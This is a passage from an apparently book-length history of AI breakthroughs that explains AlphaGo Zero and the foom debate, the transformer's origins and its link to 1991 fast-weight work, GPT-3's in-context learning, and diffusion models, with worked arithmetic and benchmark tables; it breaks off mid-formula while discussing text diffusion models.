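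Removing human data may have contributed less to AlphaGo Zero's strength than the new architecture and learning algorithm, though it got most of the attention. AlphaGo Master used the same architecture and algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and kept the hand-designed features and rollouts. It was rated 4,858, against 3,739 for the version that played Lee Sedol. About three quarters of the improvement from that version to AlphaGo Zero was already present in Master, which still used human knowledge. The comparison is rough, since the training runs of Master and AlphaGo Zero may have differed in other ways.

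Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), at University College London, independently found the same learning method, which they called expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. The network (the fast apprentice) learns to imitate the search (the slow expert), and the improved network then makes the search stronger. They tested the method on a 9-by-9 board of Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Adding a trained policy network to the search let it win 97% of games against the plain search, while doubling the number of simulations won only 56%. Their final program won 75% of games against MoHex 1.0, a former computer champion, when both used 10,000 simulations per move.

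Anthony and colleagues published their first version before the AlphaGo Zero paper came out but after DeepMind had submitted it, and they estimate that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times more computation. Xiaoxiao Guo and co-workers had come close in 2014, when they trained a network to imitate tree search on Atari games but did not use the network to improve the search. Two groups later completed this loop within months of each other, so the parts were probably ready and several people could have taken the remaining step. In December 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi and Go, with a separately trained network for each game.

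### The argument over what it showed

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in 2008 whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". Hanson expected progress to depend on a lot of accumulated knowledge and on specialised components from many companies, while Yudkowsky expected a few improvements in basic design to matter far more.

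In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, written in October 2017, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. The program played better Go than people did, without using any of the knowledge they had built up over centuries. One laboratory had built it without relying on a market of specialised Go components. And in about two years, programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human. Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI, but argued that Hanson's view should have predicted slower progress even on a narrow task.

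Hanson replied that computer science had always had some simple general tools, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, that beat people at particular tasks, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. In Hanson's view, most practical problems still need complicated combinations of such tools, and managing the complexity is the hard part. Finding another tool is little evidence about whether a handful of them will ever be enough for everything. Hanson also estimated that human-level AI might be centuries away at past rates of progress, which now looks much too long.

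The details of AlphaGo Zero partly support both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Changes to the architecture added about 1,200 Elo points, which fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on design. But roughly half of that gain came from residual networks, which another company had developed for a different purpose, and that is closer to the trade in components that Hanson described. Yudkowsky mentioned residual networks too, as an existing idea that DeepMind had the expertise to use. One game could not settle the larger question. A better test would be whether later systems became more general without becoming more complicated.

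Yudkowsky used Go again in a 2023 podcast to argue that AI could pass human ability quickly, and Pope responded in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. Pope argued that DeepMind could do without human data because Go has a simple, known objective, so a computer can play any number of games and score each one exactly. Nobody can generate a million scientific advances and score the usefulness of each in the same way. Pope added that DeepMind could probably train a network to sort lists at a superhuman level in about a second, and nobody would take that as a sign of sudden progress towards general intelligence.

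The comparison with sorting is hasty, because success at Go was more informative. Computers had always been good at sorting, but experts had expected Go to take another decade. The point about scoring is stronger because it identifies what AlphaGo Zero's method needs, though it leaves open how many other tasks meet that requirement. Mathematics and programming partly do, because developers can use automatic checks to train reasoning models on them.

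### The four tests on AlphaGo

AlphaGo's parts were between one and about sixty years old, and nearly all of them had already worked in some game-playing program. The novelty was mostly in how they were connected. In 2016 AlphaGo used its networks to guide the search, and in 2017 AlphaGo Zero also used the search results to train its network. In Henderson and Clark's terms, these new connections were architectural innovations, though AlphaGo Zero also replaced one kind of network with another.

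AlphaGo was a new paradigm for at most one small field, computer Go, where it changed research practice a great deal. Programmers had spent years on hand-made patterns, opening books and shortcuts for estimating the value of a move. In 2016, Silver and colleagues left out several standard shortcuts because these seemed to add nothing once the policy network guided the search. Later programs such as Leela Zero and KataGo copied AlphaGo Zero's method, which made it an exemplar in Kuhn's sense. But success still meant winning games, and the rest of machine learning didn't reorganise around tree search as it had around deep networks after AlexNet.

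The existing tools for judging Go programs worked only partly on AlphaGo. Matches against other players still showed how strong each new version was, but ratings needed more care than before. When AlphaGo's versions mostly played one another, their Elo ratings came out unrealistically high, and Silver and colleagues had to include the results against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to correct them. Engineers could also inspect the search tree, which records the continuations the program explored and how it rated them. The tree doesn't explain why the network gave a position a particular value. Understanding that requires looking inside the network, as researchers later did when they searched AlphaZero for human chess concepts.

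In 2016, small gains in predicting expert moves had come with large gains in playing strength, so developers could use prediction accuracy as a rough guide to how good a network was. This stopped working when DeepMind removed human games from the training data, because playing well no longer meant playing like a person. For the 2017 paper, DeepMind trained a second network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture on human games. It correctly predicted 54% of moves in professional games, compared with 49% for AlphaGo Zero's own network. Yet within its first day of training, AlphaGo Zero had overtaken the program that used the human-trained network. Losing this measurement did no harm in Go, because developers could still use the score to tell which program was better.

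## Transformers and large language models

Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017. Most of its parts were only a few years old, and their origins are easy to trace. GPT-3, which OpenAI published three years later, is harder to classify because it could do something new even though it had almost no new parts.

Before 2017 the leading translation programs were mostly recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time, updating a fixed-length list of numbers that summarizes the words so far. The most successful kind, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), dates from 1997. In the simplest design, the summary of a fifty-word sentence was no longer than the summary of a five-word one. The network also had to finish each word before starting the next. GPUs are fast because they do thousands of calculations at once, so processing words in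 sequence left much of their capacity unused.

### How attention works

Attention gives a network direct access to every word in a text, however far away it is. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers, or vectors, using weights that it learned in training. The query describes what information the word needs, the key describes what it can offer to other words, and the value is the information itself. Vaswani and colleagues combine them as follows:

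$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, one word per row, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key. The product $QK^{\top}$ contains a score for every pair of words. Each score is the dot product of a query and a key, calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. Softmax turns a word's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The word's output is the weighted average of all the values.

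Take the phrase "river bank", and suppose the network is updating "bank", which could refer to land beside water or to a place that keeps money. Let the query for "bank" be (2, 0, 1, 1), the key for "river" (2, 1, 1, 1) and the key for "bank" (1, 0, 0, 0). The dot products are 6 for "river" and 2 for "bank". The keys have four entries, so we divide by $\sqrt4=2$ and get scores of 3 and 1. The weights are

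$$\frac{e^3}{e^3+e^1}\approx0.88\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{e^1}{e^3+e^1}\approx0.12$$

Suppose the first entry of each value vector stands for water and the second for money. "River" has the value (1, 0), and "bank", which is ambiguous, has (0.5, 0.5). The output is 0.88 × (1, 0) + 0.12 × (0.5, 0.5), or about (0.94, 0.06), with nearly all the weight on water. The entries of a real network's vectors rarely have such clear meanings, but the arithmetic is the same.

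The network can do this calculation for all the words of a known text at once. But attention doesn't account for word order, so the transformer adds a pattern of numbers to each word's vector to mark its position.

### Where the parts came from

Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a recurrent translation program in 2014. Each time the program produced a French word, it computed new weights over all the English words instead of relying on one summary of the sentence. Its score rose from 17.8 to 26.8 on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one. The program used a small neural network to score the match between words, but other researchers soon used dot products, which GPUs compute faster.

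In self-attention, a network applies attention within a single text, as in the "river bank" example. In 2016, Jianpeng Cheng, Li Dong and Mirella Lapata used it in a recurrent network, and Ankur Parikh and three colleagues at Google used attention without recurrence to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One of those colleagues, Jakob Uszkoreit, then proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention in translation, and his proposal led to the transformer.

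The encoder-decoder layout, in which one half of the network processes the source sentence and the other half produces the translation, had been common in neural translation since 2014. Residual connections, which AlphaGo Zero also used, date from 2015. Layer normalization, from 2016, keeps training stable by rescaling the numbers in each vector to a standard average and spread. After each attention step, the transformer passes every word separately through a small network of ReLUs, the units that AlexNet had made popular.

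Vaswani and colleagues' main contribution was to remove recurrence. Two earlier translation models, ByteNet and ConvS2S, had already replaced recurrence with convolution, but in them information needed more steps to travel between words that were further apart, whereas in a transformer it travels between any two words in one step.

Transformers also split attention into several heads. The standard transformer makes eight comparisons in parallel with vectors of 64 entries, which takes about as much computation as one comparison with vectors of 512 entries. Each head can learn to track a different relation between words.

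Their last addition was the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so with 64 entries a typical score is about 8 or −8. Softmax then gives nearly all the weight to one word, and small changes to the scores barely change the weights, so the gradients used in training are very small. Without the division, the weights in our example would have been 0.98 and 0.02, and a small change in a dot product would have moved them only about a third as far.

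### What the 2017 experiments showed

The transformer translated into German better than its rivals and took much less computation to train. In the table, an ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, and the last column estimates the number of arithmetic operations used in training for German.

| System | English–German (BLEU) | English–French (BLEU) | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
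| Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 39.9 | $2.3\times10^{19}$ |
| ConvS2S | 25.2 | 40.5 | $9.6\times10^{18}$ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.4 | 41.3 | $7.7\times10^{19}$ |
| Transformer, standard size | 27.3 | 38.1 | $3.3\times10^{18}$ |
| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 41.8 | $2.3\times10^{19}$ |

The standard transformer beat the ConvS2S ensemble at English-to-German translation with less than a twentieth of the computation. The English-to-French results are less clear. The standard transformer did worse than all three rivals in the table, and "Attention Is All You Need" gives the large transformer's score as 41.8 in one place and 41.0 in another. If the lower figure is right, the ConvS2S ensemble did slightly better than the large transformer.

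Vaswani and colleagues also changed parts of the standard model one at a time and measured the effect on a separate set of German translations. The unchanged model scored 25.8, compared with 24.9 with one attention head instead of eight and 25.4 with 32 heads. Removing dropout, a technique then five years old, lowered the score to 24.6, a larger drop than from using one head. With two layers instead of six, the model scored 23.7. Learned position markers worked about as well as the fixed ones.

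None of these experiments removed the scaling, the residual connections or the layer normalization, and none put recurrence back. In 2018 a different Google team, Mia Chen, Orhan Firat and colleagues, came close to that last test. They built a recurrent translation program with several attention heads, layer normalization and training methods like the transformer's, and it scored slightly higher than the large transformer. Good translation therefore didn't depend on removing recurrence. The more lasting benefit of removing it was that transformers made better use of large amounts of computing power.

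An early result also suggested that the design was useful beyond translation. Vaswani and colleagues trained a transformer to work out the grammatical structure of English sentences, and it scored 91.3 out of 100 after learning from only 40,000 examples. Of the earlier programs that learned from the same examples, only one did better, scoring 91.7 in one version and 93.3 in another.

### Was the transformer invented in 1991?

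In *Deep Learning*, a retrospective on his own group's work, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2020) writes that he published "the first Transformer variant" in March 1991. He means the fast weight programmer, a system of two networks. The slow network learns by gradient descent, and with every new input it changes the weights of the fast network, which serve as a short-term memory.

The evidence for the claim is a proof by Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, and its central step is short. If we take the softmax and the scaling out of attention, the output for word $t$ is the sum of the values of all the words so far, each multiplied by its score. Moving the brackets gives

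$$y_t=\sum_{\tau\le t}v_\tau\,(k_\tau^{\top}q_t)=\Bigl(\sum_{\tau\le t}v_\tau k_\tau^{\top}\Bigr)q_t=W_tq_t,\qquad W_t=W_{t-1}+v_tk_t^{\top}$$

The first expression describes attention, which stores every key and value and compares each key with the query. The last describes a fast weight programmer, which stores only the matrix $W$ and adds to it after each word. In the "river bank" example, the dot products of 6 and 2 give 6 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.5, 0.5) = (7, 1). The other route builds the matrix

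$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2.5&1&1&1\\0.5&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and multiplying this by the query (2, 0, 1, 1) also gives (7, 1). Schmidhuber is therefore right about the mathematics. Apart from some details of normalization, his 1991 network did what researchers now call linear attention.

But the proof works only without the softmax. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, explain that the softmax lets a network pick out one item sharply from a large memory. Suppose one earlier word has a score of 10 and a thousand others each have a score of 1. Softmax gives the high-scoring word 89% of the weight, while weights proportional to the scores would give it 1%. A matrix of fixed size also has limited room. Keys with 64 entries can point in at most 64 mutually perpendicular directions, and after that new memories start to interfere with old ones. In Schlag and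 colleagues' translation test, plain linear attention scored 26.8 BLEU and the standard transformer scored 27.7.

Mathematical equivalence is also a poor way to date an invention. Irie and Gershman point out that the same algebra appears in a 1964 result about perceptrons, an early kind of neural network. By that standard the transformer would date to at least 1964, although no network at the time could learn its own keys and values.

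The documented history traces the transformer to Bahdanau's translation program. The 2017 transformer paper cites Schmidhuber's paper on LSTMs among its 40 references, but not his work on fast weights. *Five Months in Munich* (2026), a newsletter commentary that argues for giving Schmidhuber more credit, still credits Vaswani and colleagues with the combination that worked on real text. That seems fair, since Schmidhuber had linear attention in 1991 but not the transformer.

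### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

In 2018 OpenAI took the decoder half of the transformer and trained it to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Schneider (2024), in *What comes after transformers?*, gives the objective of this first GPT model as maximising

$$L=\sum_i\log p(u_i\mid u_{i-k},\ldots,u_{i-1})$$

where $u_i$ is the $i$-th word, or piece of a word, and $k$ is the number of earlier ones that the model can use. If the model gives the actual next word a probability of 0.5, that word adds −0.69 to the total. At a probability of 0.01 it adds −4.6.

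Predicting text was an old objective. Bengio's group had trained a neural network to do it by 2003. Schmidhuber had used next-input prediction to pretrain recurrent networks in 1991, and in 2015 Andrew Dai and Quoc Le pretrained LSTMs to predict text before training them to classify documents. The first GPT's developers followed a similar recipe with a transformer, pretraining it on text and then training it further on labelled examples for each task.

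GPT-2 followed in 2019 with 1.5 billion weights and small changes, such as moving layer normalization earlier in each block. GPT-3, in 2020, had 175 billion weights, and Schneider describes its structure as nearly identical to GPT-2's.

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI showed that GPT-3 could pick up a task from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. If the prompt contained a few English words with their French translations and then one more English word, the model continued with the French for that word. Its weights didn't change, so it kept nothing from the examples once the prompt was gone.

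The clearest results were in arithmetic. GPT-3 solved 34% of three-digit additions when the prompt contained no solved examples, 66% with one and 80% with several. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of the addition problems and found only 17, so the model had probably not memorised the answers. Size made a large difference, as the full model solved every two-digit addition, while a version with 13 billion weights, trained in the same way, solved only about half.

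OpenAI hadn't added a component to GPT-3 for learning from examples in the prompt, or trained the model to do it, but earlier models had shown similar abilities. In 2001, Sepp Hochreiter and two colleagues showed that an LSTM with fixed weights could learn new tasks from a sequence of examples, after they had trained it on many such sequences for that purpose. GPT-2 also had a weak form of the ability. It scored 5 BLEU when translating English into French after being prompted with pairs of sentences, while GPT-3 scored about 33. Part of that improvement came from the data, since OpenAI had filtered most foreign-language pages out of GPT-2's training text. Brown and colleagues built GPT-3 partly to find out whether learning from the prompt would improve with size.

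The architecture suggests how this is possible. In the fast weight view, each word of a prompt changes a temporary set of weights, so a network can in effect learn as it processes the prompt. That doesn't explain why training on next-word prediction would teach the network to use this ability well. One possible reason is that ordinary text is full of lists, tables and repeated names, which a model can predict more easily if it can pick up a pattern partway through.

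Stephanie Chan and colleagues at DeepMind tested an idea of this kind in 2022, using sequences of handwritten characters. Their transformers learned from context when the training data resembled language in certain ways, for example when a character that had appeared once was likely to appear again soon. Recurrent networks trained on the same data did not. A 2023 study by Ivan Lee and colleagues found that many other architectures, including recurrent ones, can also learn from context, so the transformer is probably not essential. The patterns in the data may matter more than a list of components suggests, since "text from the web" would be listed as an old part whatever patterns it contained.

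GPT-3 was therefore a small change in design (how developers build or train a system) but a large change in behaviour (what the system can do). In Henderson and Clark's table, it would count as an incremental innovation because it kept both the core concepts and the links between them.

### How much of the 2017 design survives

In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (last updated April 2026), the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka notes that GPT-2 is still similar in structure to DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4, two open-weight models from 2024 and 2025. Anyone can download the weights of such models, so outsiders can see the design. Raschka lists changes to individual parts. Newer models rotate the queries and keys to mark positions, so that an attention score depends on how far apart two words are. Groups of heads share keys and values, which saves memory, and the small networks between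 attention layers use a different kind of unit.

Many models also divide those small networks into "experts". A learned router sends each word to only a few of them, so a model can have a great many weights without using them all at every step. This method, called mixture of experts, dates from the early 1990s, before the transformer.

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to the announcement on the Kimi website, the model has 2.8 trillion weights and room for a million tokens (words or pieces of words) in its prompt. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) describes it as essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, an earlier Moonshot model that used linear attention in three of every four attention layers.

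| Part | Transformer, 2017 | Typical open-weight model, 2025 | Kimi K3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only | Decoder only |
| Attention | Softmax | Softmax, with shared or compressed keys and values | Linear and softmax layers combined |
| Word positions | Wave patterns added to the input | Rotated queries and keys | No explicit markers |
| Small networks between attention layers | One per layer | Often many experts per layer | Many experts per layer, working on compressed vectors |
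| Links between layers | Residual connections | Residual connections | Attention over the outputs of earlier layers |

Researchers returned to linear attention because it requires less computation on long texts. Softmax attention compares every word with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. That hardly mattered for single sentences, but a million tokens require a great deal of computation. Linear attention uses a fast weight matrix, which stays the same size however long the text is.

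Schlag and colleagues had also improved the 1991 rule for updating the matrix. Their version, DeltaNet, first looks up what the memory already holds for a key and then writes only the correction:

$$W_t=W_{t-1}+\eta_t\,(v_t-W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

where $\eta_t$ sets the size of the correction. According to Irie and Gershman, this consistently works better than simple addition. The linear layers in Kimi K3, which Moonshot calls Kimi Delta Attention, use a refined form of this rule. Schmidhuber's work of 1991 is thus a closer ancestor of some models of 2026 than of the transformer of 2017.

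The designs of the strongest models are mostly secret, so open-weight models are only an indirect guide to them. The open-weight models aren't far behind, though. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3, at 93 days in December 2026.

### The four tests on transformers and GPT-3

The transformer's parts were much younger than AlexNet's. When it appeared, attention for translation was three years old, residual connections were two and layer normalization was one. Under our rule, an architecture is a single component, and no earlier working system had this one, so the transformer was a new component. It counts as a recombination only if we treat its layers and connections as the parts. GPT-3 is a clearer example of recombination, because its architecture, objective and optimizer had all worked before, and the main novelty was scale.

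Research practice changed a great deal. After 2017, language researchers largely gave up recurrent networks, and by 2020 others were dividing images into patches so that transformers could process them. The first GPT and BERT made it normal to pretrain one model and adapt it to each task. GPT-3 then showed that a well-written prompt could often replace this adaptation. The model became an exemplar in Kuhn's sense, and researchers began to judge models by how many tasks they could do without further training. GPT-3's design had almost nothing new, so a count of new components would have missed this last change in practice.

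Most of the existing tools kept working. Error on unseen text and BLEU scores still measured the same things, but the models became harder to inspect. Bahdanau's program produced one table of attention weights per sentence, which showed fairly directly which English words each French word depended on. The standard transformer of 2017 has 18 attention layers with eight heads each, so it produces 144 tables, most of which compare words within the same sentence.

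Behavioural testing had a different problem, which came from the new behaviour and not from the architecture. GPT-3 scored 34% or 80% on three-digit addition depending on the prompt, so a test with a single prompt could badly underestimate the model's ability. A model's failure to do something dangerous in a safety test is therefore weak evidence that it can't. Brown and colleagues responded by reporting results with no examples, one example and several, and other researchers adopted the practice. Behavioural testing did carry over to GPT-3, since this was an ordinary adjustment, but the adjustment was easy to make because OpenAI had already seen a hint of the new behaviour in GPT-2.

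## Diffusion models

The transformer and GPT-3 drew on earlier work in machine learning, but diffusion models, which became the leading way to generate images in 2021 and 2022, took their central idea from physics. A drop of ink in still water spreads until the water is evenly grey, because every particle moves at random. A diffusion model learns to reverse a similar process, starting from pure noise and removing it in small steps until a picture remains. These models are a good test case for whether borrowing from another science counts as recombination.

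### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, rescaled the brightness of each pixel from the usual range of 0 to 255 to a range of −1 to 1. They then added noise in 1,000 steps:

$$x_t=\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1}+\sqrt{\beta_t}\,z_t$$

Here $x_0$ is the original image and $z_t$ is a fresh set of random numbers, one per pixel, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The amount of noise, $\beta_t$, rises from 0.0001 in the first step to 0.02 in the last. The factor $\sqrt{1-\beta_t}$ shrinks the old values slightly, which keeps the range of pixel values from growing as noise builds up.

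A pixel with a brightness of 204 has the value 0.6 on the new scale. Take a step with $\beta=0.02$, and suppose the random number is 0.5. The new value is

$$\sqrt{0.98}\times0.6+\sqrt{0.02}\times0.5\approx0.594+0.071=0.665$$

or a brightness of about 212. One step is hard to see, but 1,000 of them leave almost nothing of the picture.

Training doesn't have to go through the steps one by one. Sums of normal random numbers are also normal, so all the steps up to $t$ collapse into one:

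$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon,\qquad \bar\alpha_t=\prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-\beta_s)$$

At step 250 the two factors are about 0.72 and 0.69, so the image and the noise have roughly equal weight. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, our pixel would be 0.72 × 0.6 + 0.69 × 0.5 ≈ 0.78. At step 1,000 the factor on the image is only 0.006.

The network receives the noisy image and the step number, and learns to predict the noise $\varepsilon$. The training procedure picks an image, a step and some noise at random, and adjusts the weights to reduce

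$$L_{\text{simple}}=\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\bigr\|^2$$

which is the squared error between the real and the predicted noise. If the network predicts 0.4 for our pixel, the error is 0.1 and the pixel adds 0.01 to the loss. The prediction also implies an estimate of the original pixel, (0.78 − 0.69 × 0.4) / 0.72 ≈ 0.70, compared with the true value of 0.6.

To generate a new image, the program starts with random numbers at step 1,000, subtracts a small part of the predicted noise, adds a little fresh noise and repeats. Removing all the noise at once would give a blurry image, because a very noisy image could have come from many different pictures and the best single guess is their average. Ho and colleagues observed that the broad features appear first and the details last.

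### The line from physics

The noising rule above comes from *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015), which also used 1,000 steps for most of its images. Its idea of gradually turning one probability distribution into another came from statistical physics. Statisticians had already borrowed that idea to estimate quantities in models defined in some other way, but Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues used the gradual process itself as the model.

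Diffusion models also rely on William Feller's 1949 result on the mathematics of diffusion. If each step that adds noise is small enough, the step that reverses it has the same mathematical form. When the noise is normally distributed, the reverse step is therefore approximately normal too, and a network only has to estimate its mean and spread. This turns generating an image into a long series of easy prediction problems.

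Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues trained their networks to raise a lower bound on the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to real data. On handwritten digits, their model scored 317 bits, close to the 325 bits of a generative adversarial network (GAN), where higher is better. In a GAN, one network makes images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones. Few researchers took up the diffusion method over the next five years.

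### The line from score matching

The other line began with a problem in statistics. The probabilities of all possible images must add up to 1. A model can easily give each image $x$ a positive number $\phi(x)$, but to turn these numbers into probabilities we have to divide each one by their total, $Z$. Even for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, nobody could compute that total.

Hyvärinen (2005), in *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching*, avoided the sum by working with the gradient of the log-probability, which researchers now call the score. Since

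$$\log p(x)=\log\phi(x)-\log Z$$

and $Z$ is the same for every image, it disappears when we take the gradient. The score gives the direction in which to change an image to make it more probable. Hyvärinen's method fits a model by matching its score to that of the data, but it needs derivatives that are expensive to compute for a deep network. In 2011 Pascal Vincent found a cheaper way, which was to add noise to the data and train a network to point from each noisy example back towards the clean one.

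Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, turned this into an image generator. They trained one network on ten levels of noise. To generate an image, they repeatedly moved it a little in the direction of the score and added a little fresh noise, starting with the score for the highest noise level and working down. With only the lowest level, the method failed to produce reasonable images, because generation starts far from any real picture and the network had learned too little about those regions. This line of work also borrowed from physics. The procedure of moving and adding noise is called Langevin dynamics, after Paul Langevin, who described the random motion of particles in a fluid in 1908.

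### Why predicting noise amounts to estimating the score

Ho and colleagues joined the two lines by showing that a network trained to predict noise also learns the score. If we know the clean image $x_0$, the noisy image $x_t$ has a normal distribution with mean $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0$ and variance $1-\bar\alpha_t$. The gradient of its log-probability is

$$\nabla\log q(x_t\mid x_0)=-\frac{x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0}{1-\bar\alpha_t}=-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

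When the program generates an image, there is no known $x_0$, so we need the score of noisy images in general. Their distribution is $q(x_t)=\int q(x_t\mid x_0)\,q(x_0)\,dx_0$. Taking the gradient and dividing by $q(x_t)$ gives an average over all the clean images that could have led to $x_t$:

$$\nabla\log q(x_t)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla\log q(x_t\mid x_0)\,\big|\,x_t\bigr]=-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\mid x_t]}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

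The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, so a perfectly trained network outputs $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\mid x_t]$. This output is the score multiplied by $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, so subtracting the predicted noise moves the image towards more probable ones.

Ho and colleagues also showed that when the network predicts noise, the 2015 objective becomes a weighted sum of these same squared errors. Two groups had thus arrived at nearly the same method from different starting points. Ho and colleagues then dropped the weights, which gave the simple loss.

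### The results on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. Researchers judged generated images mainly by two measures, both based on an existing image classifier. The Inception score (higher is better) measures how varied and easy to classify the images are. The Fréchet inception distance, or FID (lower is better), compares the features of generated images with those of real ones. The table gives results for models that had no class labels.

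| Model | Method | Inception score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated PixelCNN | One pixel at a time | 4.60 | 65.93 |
| Song and Ermon | Score matching | 8.87 | 25.32 |
| SNGAN | GAN | 8.22 | 21.7 |
| SNGAN-DDLS | GAN with better sampling | 9.09 | 15.42 |
| StyleGAN2 + ADA | GAN | 9.74 | 3.26 |
| Ho and colleagues, weighted loss | Diffusion | 7.67 | 13.51 |
| Ho and colleagues, simple loss | Diffusion | 9.46 | 3.17 |

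Diffusion had caught up with the best GAN but had not clearly beaten it. StyleGAN2 had a higher Inception score, and with class labels it reached an FID of 2.67. It was also well ahead on larger pictures of churches, with an FID of 3.86 against diffusion's 7.89. The result was still remarkable because, as far as Ho and colleagues knew, nobody had previously shown that diffusion models could produce high-quality images.

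### Why it took five years

Song and Ermon thought the 2015 method was "not very scalable", because training had to simulate thousands of tiny steps. That seems too harsh, since the formula that jumps straight to step $t$ follows from the 2015 noising rule, and the 2015 objective is a sum over steps, so training can use one random step at a time. Computing power doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle either. The 2020 CIFAR-10 model trained in 10.6 hours on hardware similar to eight GPUs, and a well-equipped laboratory could have trained it in 2015 by waiting longer.

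A lack of suitable networks explains part of the delay. Ho and colleagues used a U-Net, which shrinks an image in stages to capture its overall layout and then enlarges it again, with direct links between matching stages to preserve detail. Researchers at the University of Freiburg introduced the U-Net for medical images in May 2015, two months after the diffusion paper. The 2020 version also used residual connections, self-attention and the transformer's position markers, which indicated the step number.

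An experiment by Ho and colleagues shows roughly how much the network contributed. When they trained their modern network on an objective close to that of 2015, with a learned mean and spread, its FID was 23.69, about as good as Song and Ermon's. Keeping the spread fixed lowered the FID to 13.22. Predicting noise instead of the mean made little difference by itself (13.51), and predicting the mean with an unweighted loss made training unstable. They reached 3.17 only by combining noise prediction with the unweighted loss.

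The choice of measure probably mattered too. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues judged their models mostly by likelihood, and FID didn't exist until 2017. The simple loss greatly improved the images but made the likelihood slightly worse, because it puts less weight on the steps with very little noise, where the network learns details that people can't see. Researchers who judged by likelihood alone would have rejected it. GANs were also already making sharp images in a single pass, so researchers had little reason to work on a method that needed a thousand passes.

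### Taking Stable Diffusion apart

In August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text descriptions. Anyone could download its weights. Its design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021).

| Part | What it does | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Image compressor | Turns a 512-by-512 picture into a 64-by-64 grid of short vectors, and back | VQGAN (2020), by members of the same research group |
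| Denoising network | Predicts the noise in the compressed image | U-Net (2015), with the loss of Ho and colleagues |
| Text encoder | Turns the prompt into vectors | A new transformer in the research model; OpenAI's CLIP (2021) in the released version |
| Cross-attention | Lets the words influence each part of the picture | The transformer (2017) |

Cross-attention uses the same formula as in the "river bank" example, but the queries come from positions in the picture and the keys and values come from the words. *A-STAR* (2023) describes how the program encodes the prompt, draws a random compressed image, removes noise from it many times, and decodes it into pixels. The attention weights for a word such as "cat" are high in the part of the picture where the cat appears.

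The compressor cut the compute needed to train the system. Training the strongest diffusion models on pixels took 150 to 1,000 GPU-days, and much of that compute went into details too fine to notice. Rombach and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train models with different amounts of compression. After two million training steps, a model that shrank each side of the picture eightfold had an FID 38 points better than a model working on pixels. Shrinking each side 32-fold lost too much detail.

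Compressing images first was an old idea. Earlier systems had trained transformers to predict the compressed codes one at a time, but this needed heavier compression to keep the sequences short. A few groups had also tried score-based models on compressed images. The novelty was mainly in combining mild compression with a denoising network that works on a two-dimensional grid, and using attention to connect that network to text. The system also uses part of the rival method, GANs, because its compressor trains against a GAN-style critic.

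Rombach and colleagues also used guidance, a technique from Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans. The network predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the program exaggerates the difference. Guidance cut the FID on a standard set of captioned photographs from 23.31 to 12.63. OpenAI's GLIDE scored slightly better, at 12.24, with about four times as many weights.

### Diffusion models that write text

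Words don't have shades of brightness, so diffusion models for text need another kind of noise. Most hide words instead. LLaDA, a language model from 2025, trains a transformer to minimise

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\frac1t\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_t)\Bigr]$$

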